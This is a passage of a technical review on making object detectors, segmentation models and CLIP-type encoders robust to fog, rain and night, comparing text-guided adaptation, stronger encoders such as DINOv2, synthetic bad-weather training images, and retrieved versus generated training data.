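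Vidit and colleagues also repeated the training with irrelevant words ("desert", "ocean", "forest" and "mountain"). Training with the weather words gave scores 2.1 points higher at rainy dusk and 2.8 points higher on rainy nights, so the words' meaning seems to matter in rain. In fog and on clear nights, the difference was only about half a point, which could be chance. The rain in the test images is computer-rendered and some of the fog is simulated, so gains in real weather could differ.

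The ImageNet baseline was also rather weak. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists higher scores for Faster R-CNN, including 35.8 on clear nights and 33.5 in fog. CLIP the Gap's total gain over those scores is about 1 point on clear nights and 5 in fog.

### Where results on this test stand now

PODA and LADS also use text to adapt a model. PODA changes the average and spread of each feature in a clear picture until the picture's embedding approaches that of a description. LADS trains a small network to move whole-image embeddings from one condition to another, which suits classification better than detection. According to Li and colleagues, PODA scored 44.4 in fog and averaged 37.1 over the four unseen conditions, while CLIP the Gap averaged 31.6.

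But Hümmer and colleagues' fine-tuned CLIP detector averaged 36.9 with the same type of encoder and no weather descriptions. Careful fine-tuning therefore seems to work about as well as PODA's descriptions, although the comparison is inexact because the training settings differed.

*FOUND* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison because it makes two additions to CLIP the Gap and keeps the other training settings. The first splits each training picture into amplitudes, which mostly reflect style and lighting, and phases, which mostly reflect shapes, then blends the amplitudes with those of another clear-day picture. The second pulls together the features of objects in the same category. Together, they raised the score by 0.4 points in fog and by 2.1 to 3.1 points in the other three conditions. The average gain of about 2 points is larger than the 1.2 points that the weather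 descriptions had added, even though the blending uses no information about weather.

Too much blending hurts performance. When Wang and colleagues altered every picture instead of half of them, and left out the second addition, the fog score fell from 38.5 to 33.2.

The largest improvement came from replacing CLIP's encoder with DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. Li and colleagues' method, Cauvis, keeps DINOv2 frozen and adds small trainable modules to each layer. They are meant to stop the detector from relying on superficial clues, such as assuming that a large white vehicle is a truck. *GIFT* (2026) describes a method that multiplies some of DINOv2's frozen weight matrices by learned reflections,

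$$H=I-2vv^{\top},\qquad \lVert v\rVert=1.$$

Since $H^{\top}H=I$, a reflection preserves the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them, which is meant to avoid the distortion that ordinary fine-tuning causes. A separate scaling step then strengthens or weakens individual features to suit the task.

All the detectors in this table are versions of Faster R-CNN.

| Method | Encoder | Weather descriptions | Clear night | Rainy dusk | Rainy night | Foggy day | Mean |
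|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ImageNet | No | 35.8 | 28.0 | 14.2 | 33.5 | 27.9 |
| CLIP the Gap | CLIP | Yes | 36.9 | 32.3 | 18.7 | 38.5 | 31.6 |
| FOUND | CLIP | Yes | 39.1 | 35.4 | 20.8 | 38.9 | 33.6 |
| Frozen encoder | DINOv2 | No | 55.4 | 59.0 | 43.4 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Cauvis | DINOv2 | No | 58.3 | 61.3 | 44.1 | 52.3 | 54.0 |
| GIFT | DINOv2 | No | 61.7 | 64.4 | 47.1 | 54.9 | 57.0 |

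Switching from the ImageNet encoder to a frozen DINOv2 adds 24 points. Cauvis adds 2 more and GIFT adds 5. Li and colleagues report gains of 15.9 to 31.4 points over earlier methods, but most of the improvement comes from the encoder.

DINOv2 also improves the detector in clear weather, though by less. When Li and colleagues switched encoders in another comparison, using a newer detector, the clear-day score rose from 54.5 to 66.9 and the average over the four unseen conditions rose from 29.1 to 51.1. Size alone doesn't explain the advantage. With a similar detector, *GIFT* reports averages of 54.1 for the large DINOv2, 46.2 for the huge version of SAM (an encoder trained to outline objects) and 40.0 for the large EVA-02.

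Despite these results, descriptions might still be useful with a strong encoder. DINOv2 has no text encoder of its own, so a developer can't find a direction in its features directly by subtracting one sentence's embedding from another's.

### Naming the weather in the prompt

A much simpler method leaves the model unchanged and mentions the conditions in the category descriptions. *DomainVerse* (Hou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 457,570 images from a game engine. The images show 14 kinds of animals and vehicles, and vary in weather, season, light, viewing angle and how much of the subject is hidden. A typical prompt was "a photo of a bus in clear autumn day from side with light occlusion". A second version added a language model's description of what such conditions look like.

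There is a mathematical reason to expect little from this. Suppose the extra words moved every category's embedding by the same vector $s$. For a picture with embedding $u$, the margin between "bus" and "truck" would be

$$u\cdot(g_{\text{bus}}+s)-u\cdot(g_{\text{truck}}+s)=u\cdot(g_{\text{bus}}-g_{\text{truck}}),$$

so the answer would stay the same. The words can help only to the extent that they affect the categories differently, for example because "a bus in fog" means more to the encoder than "bus" plus "fog".

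The table shows the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 in per cent.

| Condition | Standard prompt | Conditions named | Conditions described in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 48.3 | 50.6 | 51.0 |
| Fog | 49.7 | 51.9 | 52.4 |
| Rain | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Sandstorm | 39.9 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| Night | 43.2 | 45.0 | 46.1 |

Naming the conditions in the prompt raised accuracy by about 2.3 points in both clear weather and fog, so it didn't make the model more robust to fog. The prompts also mention season, time of day, viewpoint and occlusion, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weather words. Oddly, CLIP was more accurate in fog than in clear weather even with the standard prompt. The simulated fog may have been thin, or it may have hidden distracting backgrounds, which is how Hou and colleagues explain a similar result for snow.

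The method also requires the user to know the conditions. The game engine supplied them in this experiment, but a car would have to infer them from its cameras or other sensors.

### Giving a model an estimate of the weather

Gella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *WeatherProof*, let CLIP estimate the weather. They point out that it is often a mixture, because rain and snow tend to come with fog. In their method, CLIP embeds the picture as $x$, and a small network turns $x$ into 20 weights $v_n$, one for each of 20 weather descriptions with embeddings $y_n$. The method then joins the weighted sum of the descriptions to the picture's own embedding:

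$$c=\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{20}v_n\,y_n\,;\;x\Big].$$

A segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel, uses $c$ at several stages. It also trains on images of bad weather, so the descriptions supplement these images rather than replace them.

Gella and colleagues built a dataset of 174,000 images that pairs bad-weather pictures with clear ones of the same scenes. On the dataset's bad-weather test images, their method raised the mIoU of InternImage, a large segmentation model, from 46.5% to 51.2%. On the fog, rain and snow images of ACDC, the score rose from 76.2% to 82.6%. The paper's headline figures of 10.2% and 8.44% are these gains divided by the starting scores.

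Little of the gain comes from the model's extra size, since a version with additional weights but no CLIP reached only 47.3% on the first test. A version with a conventional classifier of weather and scenery in place of CLIP reached 49.0%. But the segmentation model also receives the image's own embedding $x$, and the published comparisons include no version with $x$ alone. Reducing the 20 descriptions to four lowered the score by less than half a point. Much of the benefit may therefore come from CLIP's image encoder rather than the descriptions.

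The gains are also uneven. When Gella and colleagues added their method to Rein, which trains small modules inside a frozen encoder, the ACDC score rose from 76.4% to 82.3% in fog but fell from 79.5% to 76.2% in snow. At night, their InternImage model scored 59.3%, below the 65.3% of HRNet, an older network. None of the 20 descriptions covers darkness, and Gella and colleagues consider night outside the method's scope.

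### Prompts instead of dehazing

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Prompt vs. Image Enhancement* that the common practice of dehazing a picture before looking for objects in it is unreliable. A dehazing network treats all pixels alike, so it may improve the background but not a distant pedestrian. It can also add patterns that people can't see but that cause detection errors.

Their alternative changes only how the detector learns. They crop each labelled object out of a hazy training picture, and CLIP compares the crop with two descriptions, such as "a photo of a bus" and "a photo without bus". If the similarities are $s^+$ and $s^-$, the object's weight is

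$$w=\frac{e^{s^-}}{e^{s^-}+e^{s^+}}.$$

During training, they multiply the classification loss for that object by $e^{\alpha w}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect, so mistakes on badly obscured objects count for more. Later in training, an extra module lowers the weight of objects that the detector already recognises confidently and raises the weight of the rest. The finished detector doesn't need CLIP, so it runs as fast as before.

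With ordinary cosine similarities, this formula would give clear and hazy objects nearly the same weight. Suppose a clear bus has similarities of 0.27 and 0.22 to the two descriptions, and a hazy one has 0.22 and 0.25. The clear bus gets a weight of 0.49 and the hazy one 0.51. If the similarities are first multiplied by 100, as in CLIP's own classification, the weights become 0.01 and 0.95. The software presumably applies a similar scale. CLIP may also respond to "a photo without bus" mainly as a mention of a bus, because web captions rarely list what a picture lacks.

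Pang and colleagues report that their method detects better in haze than earlier methods and also works in low light and underwater. Like Gella and colleagues' method, it needs bad-weather images for training, so it is an alternative to dehazing but not to collecting or simulating such images.

### What a description leaves out

The direction from one sentence's embedding to another's may contain more than weather. Web photographs of fog probably show many harbours and forests, so moving a car's features towards "fog" could also move them towards boats or trees. Part of each direction in CLIP the Gap also reflects a change of phrasing, because the bad-weather descriptions begin "an image taken on a" and the daytime one begins "an image taken during the".

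In a plot by Vidit and colleagues, the altered clear-day embeddings form clusters arranged much like those of real pictures from the other conditions. But the plot reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, so it is evidence of only a rough resemblance.

A sentence also doesn't specify how strong an effect is or where in the picture it occurs. CLIP the Gap gives every direction the same length, so the target for a cloudy day is as far from the original as the target for a snowy night. It then adds the same numbers to every part of the feature map, although real fog obscures distant objects far more than near ones.

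A description of the weather cannot restore what fog has hidden from the camera. Gella and colleagues illustrate this failure with a scene in which fog completely covers the background, and they expect similar trouble from large snowflakes close to the lens. A detector might learn from descriptions to accept fainter evidence of a truck, but the image must still contain some evidence of it.

Overcast skies are largely untested here too. "Cloudy" is among CLIP the Gap's weather words, but the five-condition set has no overcast category, so it is unknown whether the word helped. Hou and colleagues left cloudy weather out of their dataset because they thought it differed too little from the other conditions.

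A description could save the most work for tunnels, because real images of them are so scarce, but none of these studies tried describing one. The description would also have to do more than a description of fog. Moving the features of a city street towards "inside a tunnel" might add lamplight and concrete walls, but the bounding boxes in the training data would still mark the pedestrians on the pavement.

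## Does training on synthetic bad-weather images help?

Training on synthetic images of bad weather usually helps a little. In the most informative experiments, conventional detectors and segmentation models gained about 1 to 4 points, though some sets of images made them worse. There is much less evidence about CLIP and SigLIP. The largest improvement for a driving planner was measured on test images whose rain and dusk were also generated by software.

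### Four ways to make bad weather

The main methods for making synthetic bad-weather images are physical simulation, translation between collections of real images, text-guided editing, and generation from text alone. They differ mostly in how much of a real, labelled scene they preserve.

Physical simulation starts with a clear photograph and calculates how the weather would change it. *A-BDD* (Assion, Gressner and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 1,820 daytime photographs from BDD100K. A neural network estimated the distance to every pixel, so that simulated fog could obscure distant objects more than near ones. Other steps turned the sky grey and added falling rain, reflections on the road and drops on the lens. As in *Foggy Cityscapes*, the new images keep the original boxes and outlines. These labels become misleading when the simulated fog or rain hides an object completely.

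Translation learns from two collections of real pictures, such as night and day, which need not show the same places. In CycleGAN, a well-known method, one network $G$ turns night pictures into day-like ones and another network $F$ does the reverse. Two more networks learn to tell the results from real pictures, which pushes $G$ and $F$ towards realism. A further term in the training loss compares each picture with its own round trip, pixel by pixel:

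$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}=\mathbb{E}_x\lVert F(G(x))-x\rVert_1+\mathbb{E}_y\lVert G(F(y))-y\rVert_1 .$$

Here $x$ is a night picture and $y$ a day picture. The term discourages the networks from losing objects, but it measures only how well the round trip restores the original picture. If $G$ paints over a parked car and $F$ reliably paints it back, the loss stays low even though the car is missing from the day-like picture and its label remains.

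In text-guided editing, a developer gives an image editor a photograph and an instruction such as "make it rain". Some generators instead draw a new picture from the labelled layout (the map, boxes and distances). Editing can keep details such as each car's colour and make, which generation from a layout loses unless the layout records them. Both methods reuse the original labels, but both can redraw things they should leave alone. *CLAP* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an editor to turn street scenes into dusk and instructed it not to "add, remove, move, or alter any car", presumably because editors tend to do so.

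Generating images from text alone involves no original scene to preserve, and it can produce situations that nobody has photographed. However, people have to draw the bounding boxes by hand, which removes much of the saving. The labels match what the annotators see in the image, even when an object such as a car is badly drawn.

### Simulated weather tested on real rain

Assion and colleagues made 35 versions of their set of 1,820 photographs by applying each of seven effects at five strengths. They started with DeepLabv3, a conventional segmentation model trained on BDD100K, which had an mIoU of 61.4% on BDD100K and 50.7% on ACDC's real rain images. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each version for 30 more passes through the images. The table gives the mIoU of these copies on the real rain images.

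| Simulated effect | Mildest version | Strongest version | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain streaks | 51.7% | 51.6% | 51.8% |
| Wet street (lens drops in the two strongest) | 51.4% | 51.6% | 51.1% |
| Shadows and sun glare | 51.2% | 50.7% | 51.0% |
| Overcast sky | 50.8% | 50.3% | 50.9% |
| Puddles | 50.6% | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Dense fog | 50.7% | 49.3% | 50.2% |
| All rain effects combined, with fog | 50.8% | 48.4% | 49.9% |

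The best single version, with fairly light rain streaks, reached 52.1%, a gain of 1.4 points. The paper reports this as 2.8% because it divides the gain by the starting score. A few classes, including buses and traffic lights, improved by more than 10%. Eleven of the 35 versions lowered the score.

Even 1.4 points is probably an overestimate. Assion and colleagues kept the best of the 30 passes for each copy, and they chose it using the same rain images as for the final score. They also didn't train a copy on the 1,820 unaltered photographs, so the effect of the simulated weather can't be separated from the effect of extra training. Pictures with added sun glare raised the score in rain by 0.3 points on average, more than pictures with puddles did, even though glare has no obvious connection to rain.

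The most complete simulation of rain did worst, probably because it exaggerated the weather. A separate network, which Assion and colleagues had trained to recognise weather in real web photographs, classified more than 91% of the images in the three strongest versions of this simulation as fog. The haze must have been more noticeable than the rain, and it may also have hidden objects that were still in the labels.

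A-BDD is one of the few datasets with simulated overcast skies, but its retraining experiment covered only rain. Nobody has shown that simulated overcast images improve recognition under real cloud. There may be little to gain, because CLIP already produces similar embeddings for real overcast and clear images in BDD100K. CMMD, a measure of the distance between collections of CLIP embeddings, was 0.15 between clear and overcast images and 0.64 between clear and rainy ones. Some of this similarity may come from the tags, since Assion and colleagues often found it hard to tell whether a picture belonged in the clear or overcast category.

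### Can a score pick out the useful images?

Training a model on every candidate set is expensive, so a cheap score that predicted the benefit would be valuable. The usual candidate is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. A standard image network converts each picture in two collections into a list of features. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average features of the collections, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the matrices that describe how the features vary together, then

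$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

The distance is zero when the averages and the variation are the same. Computing it requires no labels, only some real pictures of the target weather.

Across the 35 versions, FID to ACDC's rain images correlated with the score after training at −0.77, and CMMD, which uses CLIP embeddings, at −0.53. Assion and colleagues conclude that such measures, and FID in particular, can guide the choice of training data.

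This conclusion holds for weeding out bad sets but not for choosing among good ones. Nine of the 35 versions have an FID above 130, and eight of these contain dense fog or heavy combined rain. Among the other 26, the correlation between FID and score in the published figures is about +0.2, which is weak and in the wrong direction. The version closest to real rain by FID had the strongest puddles and scored only 50.8%. A crude fog overlay from the free image-processing library Albumentations had an FID of 235, far worse than any version in A-BDD, and still raised the score to 51.3%. A few hundred labelled photographs of real rain would be a better guide than FID.

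### Pictures made from text alone

In *WEDGE*, Marathe, Ramanan and colleagues (2023) used the image generator DALL-E 2 to generate 3,360 pictures of scenes such as trucks on a highway in fog, with 210 pictures for each of 16 kinds of weather, season or time of day. They drew 16,513 bounding boxes around objects by hand. They fine-tuned Faster R-CNN, which had been trained on ordinary photographs, on these pictures and tested it on DAWN's real bad-weather images.

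| Class in DAWN | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 69.1 | 68.1 |
| Person | 70.3 | 54.3 |
| Bus | 38.6 | 27.5 |
| Truck | 30.5 | 35.0 |
| Motorcycle | 52.2 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 30.6 | 0 |

In their abstract, Marathe and colleagues highlight a gain of 4.5 points for trucks, but the average over all six classes fell from 48.6 to 30.8, and a car that stopped detecting motorcycles would be dangerous. The zeros probably occurred because they trained only on cars, people, buses, trucks and vans. The loss for people is more informative, because DALL-E 2 drew trucks well but often drew people unrealistically. The researchers suspect that some of the people were deliberately obscured for privacy.

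The DALL-E 2 images had many other faults. Some vehicles had missing parts or merged with each other, and distant objects lacked the details that identify them. Prompts for dusty roads produced Martian landscapes with alien creatures crossing the road, and some images showed a tornado directly on top of a car. Others came out as sketches or cartoons. A detector trained on enough of these images learns to recognize pedestrians as DALL-E 2 draws them, which is of little use for detecting real pedestrians.

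The experiment has no control group, so some of the losses could come from fine-tuning on a small dataset rather than from the pictures being synthetic. Rothmeier, Huber and Knoll (2024) included a control group in *Time to Shine*. They used the image generator Midjourney to make 18,000 pictures of cars in fog, rain and snow, and labelled the cars in 1,538 of them. They trained every detector on 512 real clear-weather photographs plus 512 more pictures, which for the control group were also real clear-weather photographs.

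The scores below are average precision for cars in fog, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each is an average over several collections, including ACDC and 200 web photographs of thick fog.

| Detector | No fine-tuning | Extra clear photographs | The same, some with a fog overlay | Extra Midjourney fog pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.513 | 0.532 |
| FCOS | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.414 | 0.421 |
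| RetinaNet | 0.450 | 0.383 | 0.399 | 0.410 |
| SSD | 0.218 | 0.224 | 0.235 | 0.237 |

Training on Midjourney's fog pictures raised the scores of all four detectors by 1 to 4 points over the clear-weather control. The paper reports Faster R-CNN's gain as 8.1% relative to the control's score. On the 200 photographs of thick fog, the relative gain was 13.9%. Snow pictures raised Faster R-CNN's score in snow from 0.537 to 0.561, but rain pictures made almost no difference in rain, perhaps because many of the rainy test images look nearly clear. The fog pictures slightly lowered the score in clear weather, from 0.430 to 0.423.

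The fog overlay compares better with Midjourney than it first appears. It is a simple filter on real photographs, so it requires no image generator or new labels, and for Faster R-CNN it gave about half of Midjourney's gain. It did so with fewer foggy images. Rothmeier and colleagues applied the overlay with a probability of 25%, and only to the 512 extra photographs, so about one training image in eight was foggy at any time, compared with one in two for Midjourney.

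FCOS and RetinaNet did better in fog before any fine-tuning than after training on Midjourney's fog pictures. Rothmeier and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because the original detectors had learned from a far larger dataset. That is reasonable for judging the pictures, but the comparison still matters to a developer who already has a good detector, because this training could make it worse.

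Real photographs were also still needed. When the researchers replaced clear photographs with synthetic bad-weather ones in steps of 20%, scores in fog and snow rose until the mix was 80% synthetic. With only synthetic pictures, scores dropped sharply in every condition. Marathe and colleagues fine-tuned on synthetic pictures alone, which may explain part of their losses.

Midjourney's pictures included few distant cars. Only 9% of the cars in its fog pictures were small, compared with 28% in the real test collections, because the generator tended to deform small vehicles. Fog hides distant cars first, so the training pictures had too few of the most useful examples. The study didn't test whether 512 real foggy photographs would have done better, since its control group used clear ones.

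### Results on CLIP-type models

The most relevant experiment on a CLIP-type model uses synthetic daylight rather than synthetic bad weather. Sivaraman and colleagues wanted to recognise rain and snow in images from roadside cameras in Iowa, but the model did much worse at night. They trained CycleGAN on 2,204 unpaired sets of day and night images, then used it to make night images look like day before classifying them. The model therefore receives translated images when it is in use, not only during training.

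| Model | Night accuracy before | With translation | With contrastive training added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 67.0% | 81.0% | 85.9% |
| EVA-02 with CLIP | 63.4% | 82.5% | Not tested |
| Vision Transformer without image-text training | 52.5% | 54.2% | Not tested |

The contrastive training pulls together the embeddings of pictures with the same weather, and also the embeddings of a misclassified picture and its translation. This training accounts for about 5 of SigLIP 2's 19 points.

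Translation could easily erase the evidence needed for this task, because a generator may smooth away details such as raindrops and patches of snow. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore added a loss term for images the model had got wrong, which checks whether the classifier recognises the correct weather after translation. The generator in effect becomes part of the classifier, and it may learn either to emphasise rain or to paint in whatever pattern the classifier associates with rain. The accuracy figures can't show which of these it has learned.

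Some of the gain probably didn't come from translation. SigLIP 2's accuracy on daytime images also rose, from 89.4% to 92.5%, although these needed no brightening. Further training on difficult examples could explain this rise, and it would have helped at night too.

The published figures also don't fit together. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of day and night accuracy, so the share of night images in a test must be

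$$s=\frac{a_{\text{day}}-a_{\text{all}}}{a_{\text{day}}-a_{\text{night}}}.$$

This gives 2% for EVA-02 without translation and 16% for the best version of SigLIP 2, so the models can't all have been tested on the same mix of images. The paper mentions two test sets, one of 4,564 images and a separate one of 726 frames for measuring the effect of translation, which may explain the mismatch. If the night scores come from the 726 frames, their margin of error is only about 3 points, so chance can't explain a rise from 67% to 86%. Comparisons between the encoders are less reliable because the mix of images wasn't the same for all of them.

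In the one other experiment on a CLIP encoder, Xie and colleagues' detector improved after training on simulated fog and darkness, but they tested it on the same corruptions. Neither experiment shows that training on synthetic fog or rain helps CLIP or SigLIP recognise objects in real fog or rain.

### Edited images for a driving planner

Zhu and colleagues tested edited images on planners, which decide where the car should go. Their main experiment used ReCogDrive, which builds on a language model that accepts images. They left its weights unchanged and learned a set of vectors for each of 42 places on the road, such as a construction zone. Whenever the car reached one of these places, they inserted that place's vectors between the image and the instruction.

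The vectors that do the steering minimise a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dir}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} .$$

The first part is the planning error on difficult frames. The second favours vectors that move the model's internal representation of those frames in the direction that best separates them from normal ones. The third penalises any change to the representation of normal frames, so that ordinary driving doesn't get worse.

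Each place had only 5 to 20 difficult training frames, often from one kind of weather. Zhu and colleagues therefore used Qwen-Image-Edit, an AI image editor, to make rainy and dusk versions. The error in the table is the average distance in metres, over four seconds, between the planned path and the path a human driver took.

| Planner | Difficult frames, original | Difficult frames, edited | Normal frames, original | Normal frames, edited |
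|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive | 2.125 | 2.284 | 1.007 | 1.154 |
| With learned vectors | 1.426 | 1.877 | 0.934 | 1.178 |
| With learned vectors and edited training images | 1.408 | 1.291 | 0.928 | 1.072 |

Without edited training images, much of the benefit disappeared when the conditions changed. Training with these images reduced the error on difficult frames by 31%, from 1.877 to 1.291 metres.

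The rainy and dusk test frames were new, but according to the appendix they came from the same editor as the training frames. The planner may have adapted to the way Qwen-Image-Edit draws wet roads and orange skies. The error was lower on the edited frames (1.291) than on the original ones (1.408), which is suspicious because real rain and failing light should not make a construction zone easier. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs validation in real conditions.

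The labels are also a problem, because each edited frame keeps the path that the human driver took in the original weather. In real rain, the driver might have braked earlier or taken bends more slowly. A planner that scores well on these frames has learned to drive in the rain as if the road were dry, so the labels are fine for testing perception but poor for training a car to drive.

### Erased and invented objects

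The newest generators produce far more convincing weather than DALL-E 2 did, but the original labels may still not fit the edited images. If a generator replaces a pedestrian with mist and the labeled box remains, training penalizes the detector for finding nothing there, so it learns to report pedestrians where none are visible. If the generator adds a car that has no label, training penalizes the detector for finding it, and the detector may start to miss real cars. A few such mistakes among thousands of pictures do little harm, but a generator may repeat the same mistake many times, for example with every distant cyclist.

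In *RealWeather*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce such errors in a model that changes the weather in driving videos. They began with real bad-weather videos and used other software to make an artificial clear version of each. They then trained the model to turn the clear version back into the original, so it learned the look of rain and snow from real recordings. In later rounds, they used the model to make more realistic clear versions.

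To keep the scene intact, Ning and colleagues added a second stage of training with a reward. Segmentation software marked the lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in a video before and after the change, and the reward was larger the more these regions overlapped. The average overlap rose from 0.54 to 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match. The overlap can be low even when no objects have vanished, because a lane marking is so thin that a shift of a few pixels destroys most of its overlap, and the software may miss a car behind heavy spray. Still, the remaining gap shows how much can change in a picture that looks right. Ning and colleagues measured realism and how well the scene was preserved, but not whether training on the videos improves a detector.

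Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026) do report such a benefit in *FrozenDrive*. Their system generates images for several car cameras from a map, labelled boxes and distances, and a text prompt sets the weather. They froze Stable Diffusion, the underlying image generator, and trained only a side network that feeds in the layout. When they added even a few trainable parameters to Stable Diffusion itself, the images became less varied and followed the prompt less closely. Fine-tuning can similarly make CLIP less robust.

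Jeong and colleagues report that driving models trained with added generated images became better at perception and planning on nuScenes, especially at night and in rain. Because nuScenes consists of real recordings, this test is more convincing than one on edited frames. But Rothmeier and colleagues counted rain in 19% of nuScenes images, so the generated images probably added to real examples of rain instead of replacing them. They found no snow or fog in nuScenes, and developers would need a generator most for those conditions.

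None of these studies made training images of road tunnels. A city street would be a poor starting point for an image editor, as it is for a text description, because its labels include pedestrians on pavements. A motorway would be better, because the editor could replace the sky with a ceiling and lamps without moving the lanes or vehicles.

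## Are retrieved real images better than generated ones?

Retrieved real images are usually better than generated ones for ordinary object recognition. In the most thorough comparison, CLIP learned to identify aircraft far better from real photographs found in a web collection than from the same number of generated images. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison for fog, night or any other weather or lighting shift. Real images are also harder to find when they must combine an object with a rare condition.

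### Why searching the training images is the fair comparison

Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* that images from a generator such as Stable Diffusion can't contain more information about the world than the pictures it learned from. A developer could search those pictures directly, so generated images are worth making only if they work better than the ones a search returns. Earlier studies often compared images generated for one task with a general web collection, which confuses the effect of using generated images with the effect of choosing images to suit the task.

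The argument rests on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let $W$ be the facts about the world, $D$ the generator's training images and $S$ the images it generates. The mutual information $I(W;D)$ measures how much $D$ reveals about $W$. To someone who already has $D$, the generated images reveal nothing more about the world, so $I(W;S\mid D)=0$. The information in $D$ and $S$ together can be split in two ways:

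$$I(W;D)+I(W;S\mid D)=I(W;S)+I(W;D\mid S).$$

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right can't be negative, so $I(W;S)\le I(W;D)$.

The theorem compares the generated images with all of the training images, about two billion. A search returns only a small part of them, which could contain less useful information than a good set of generated images. The theorem also assumes that the generator has no other source of information. But Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on different data, and a language model wrote the prompts.

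A search can't return a picture that doesn't exist. A generator that has learned about buses and fog may be able to draw a bus in fog without having seen one. Geng and colleagues consider such missing combinations a promising use for generated images. Another is replacing data that a developer can't obtain, such as medical scans and other private or proprietary images. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between pneumonia classifiers trained on generated chest X-rays and those trained on matched real ones, once the researchers had cropped the generated images.

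The argument applies less to simulated fog or edited street scenes, because both start from a labelled driving photograph that the generator may never have seen. A fog simulator also uses a physical formula and the distance to each object.

### How the two pipelines work

Both pipelines start with a list of category names and produce labelled images for fine-tuning. To generate images, Geng and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 to write captions for each category, some of which also mentioned a background or another object. They then used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate an image from each caption, with the category name as its label.

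The retrieval pipeline searches LAION-2B, the web collection on which Stable Diffusion trained:

1. Find candidates. Caption matching takes every picture whose caption contains a category name. If a caption contains two names, the picture goes into both categories. Nearest-neighbour search instead uses CLIP to embed queries such as "a photo of a rose", then takes the pictures whose image or caption embeddings are closest. The limit was 2,000 neighbours per query, or 500 for ImageNet.
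2. Remove pictures that duplicate test images, along with sexual and other unsafe content.
3. Rank the pictures in each category by their CLIP similarity to the category's description, and keep the top 30%.
4. Keep at most 10,000 pictures per category, so that common categories don't dominate.

Geng and colleagues applied the 30% filter to the generated images too. For each task, they chose the search method that gave the best accuracy on validation images. This was caption matching for aircraft and flowers, whose names tend to appear in captions, and nearest-neighbour search for textures, cars and ImageNet.

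They then fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 that had been pretrained on LAION-2B. The model's training data therefore already included the retrieved images, and fine-tuning mostly focused the model on the relevant ones.

### What the comparison found

The table shows accuracy at recognising aircraft types. After fine-tuning, Geng and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on the task's own labelled photographs, so every model in the table also learned from some real aircraft pictures.

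| Images used to fine-tune CLIP | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7% |
| 250,000 generated | 70.7% |
| 500,000 generated | about 72% |
| 15,000 retrieved | about 72% |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7% |

With equal numbers of images, retrieval added 17.8 points and generation added 3.8. It took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones, a ratio of 33 to 1. Geng and colleagues apply that ratio to all 139,000 retrieved images and estimate that matching them would take nearly 5 million generated ones. That may be too few, because the figures in the table would imply 10 to 30 million if accuracy kept rising with the logarithm of the number of images, as it did in the experiment.

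Of the two models with about 72% accuracy, the one fine-tuned on retrieved images scored 39.5% in zero-shot use, without the extra linear classifier, and the one fine-tuned on generated images scored 28.9%. The encoder apparently learned from the generated images what aircraft look like in general, but not which features belong to which aircraft model.

Retrieved images did at least as well as generated ones on all five tasks. On textures, 110,000 generated images raised zero-shot accuracy from 56.3% to 59.6%, but adding more lowered it again. On ImageNet, cars and flowers, generated images sometimes lowered zero-shot accuracy below that of the original CLIP.

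When Geng and colleagues added generated images of aircraft to the 139,000 retrieved ones, accuracy was higher than with generated images alone but clearly lower than with retrieved images alone, so a developer who already has good real photographs could lose accuracy by adding generated ones. This result covers only one task, however, and Rothmeier and colleagues' detectors did benefit from a mix of real clear-weather photographs and generated fog.

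To find out why generated images did worse, Geng and colleagues added noise to retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. This adds the generator's typical flaws to a picture whose content is otherwise real. Even slight processing lowered accuracy on aircraft, while ImageNet accuracy didn't fall much until the processing was fairly strong. At that strength, the processed photographs were still better training data than fully generated images, so errors in what the generated images show must also matter. Many of the generated Airbus A320s, for example, had the wrong engines or wheels.

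CLIP's similarity score doesn't reliably catch such errors. Three obviously malformed flutes scored between 0.263 and 0.285, above the 0.249 needed to put a retrieved flute picture in the top 30%. On average, CLIP scored generated images at least as high as retrieved ones.

### Do newer generators change the result?

Newer generators don't necessarily make better training data than Stable Diffusion 1.5, though their pictures are far more convincing. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) compared a dozen generators by training a standard network on images from each. The network recognised 45.5% of real test images after training on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 39.4% after Stable Diffusion 3.0, 19.3% after Flux-dev and 9.9% after Qwen. Training on real ImageNet pictures gave 73.0%. The network trained on Qwen images scored 97.9% on new images from Qwen, so it had learned its training images well, but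 those images were probably too alike within each category.

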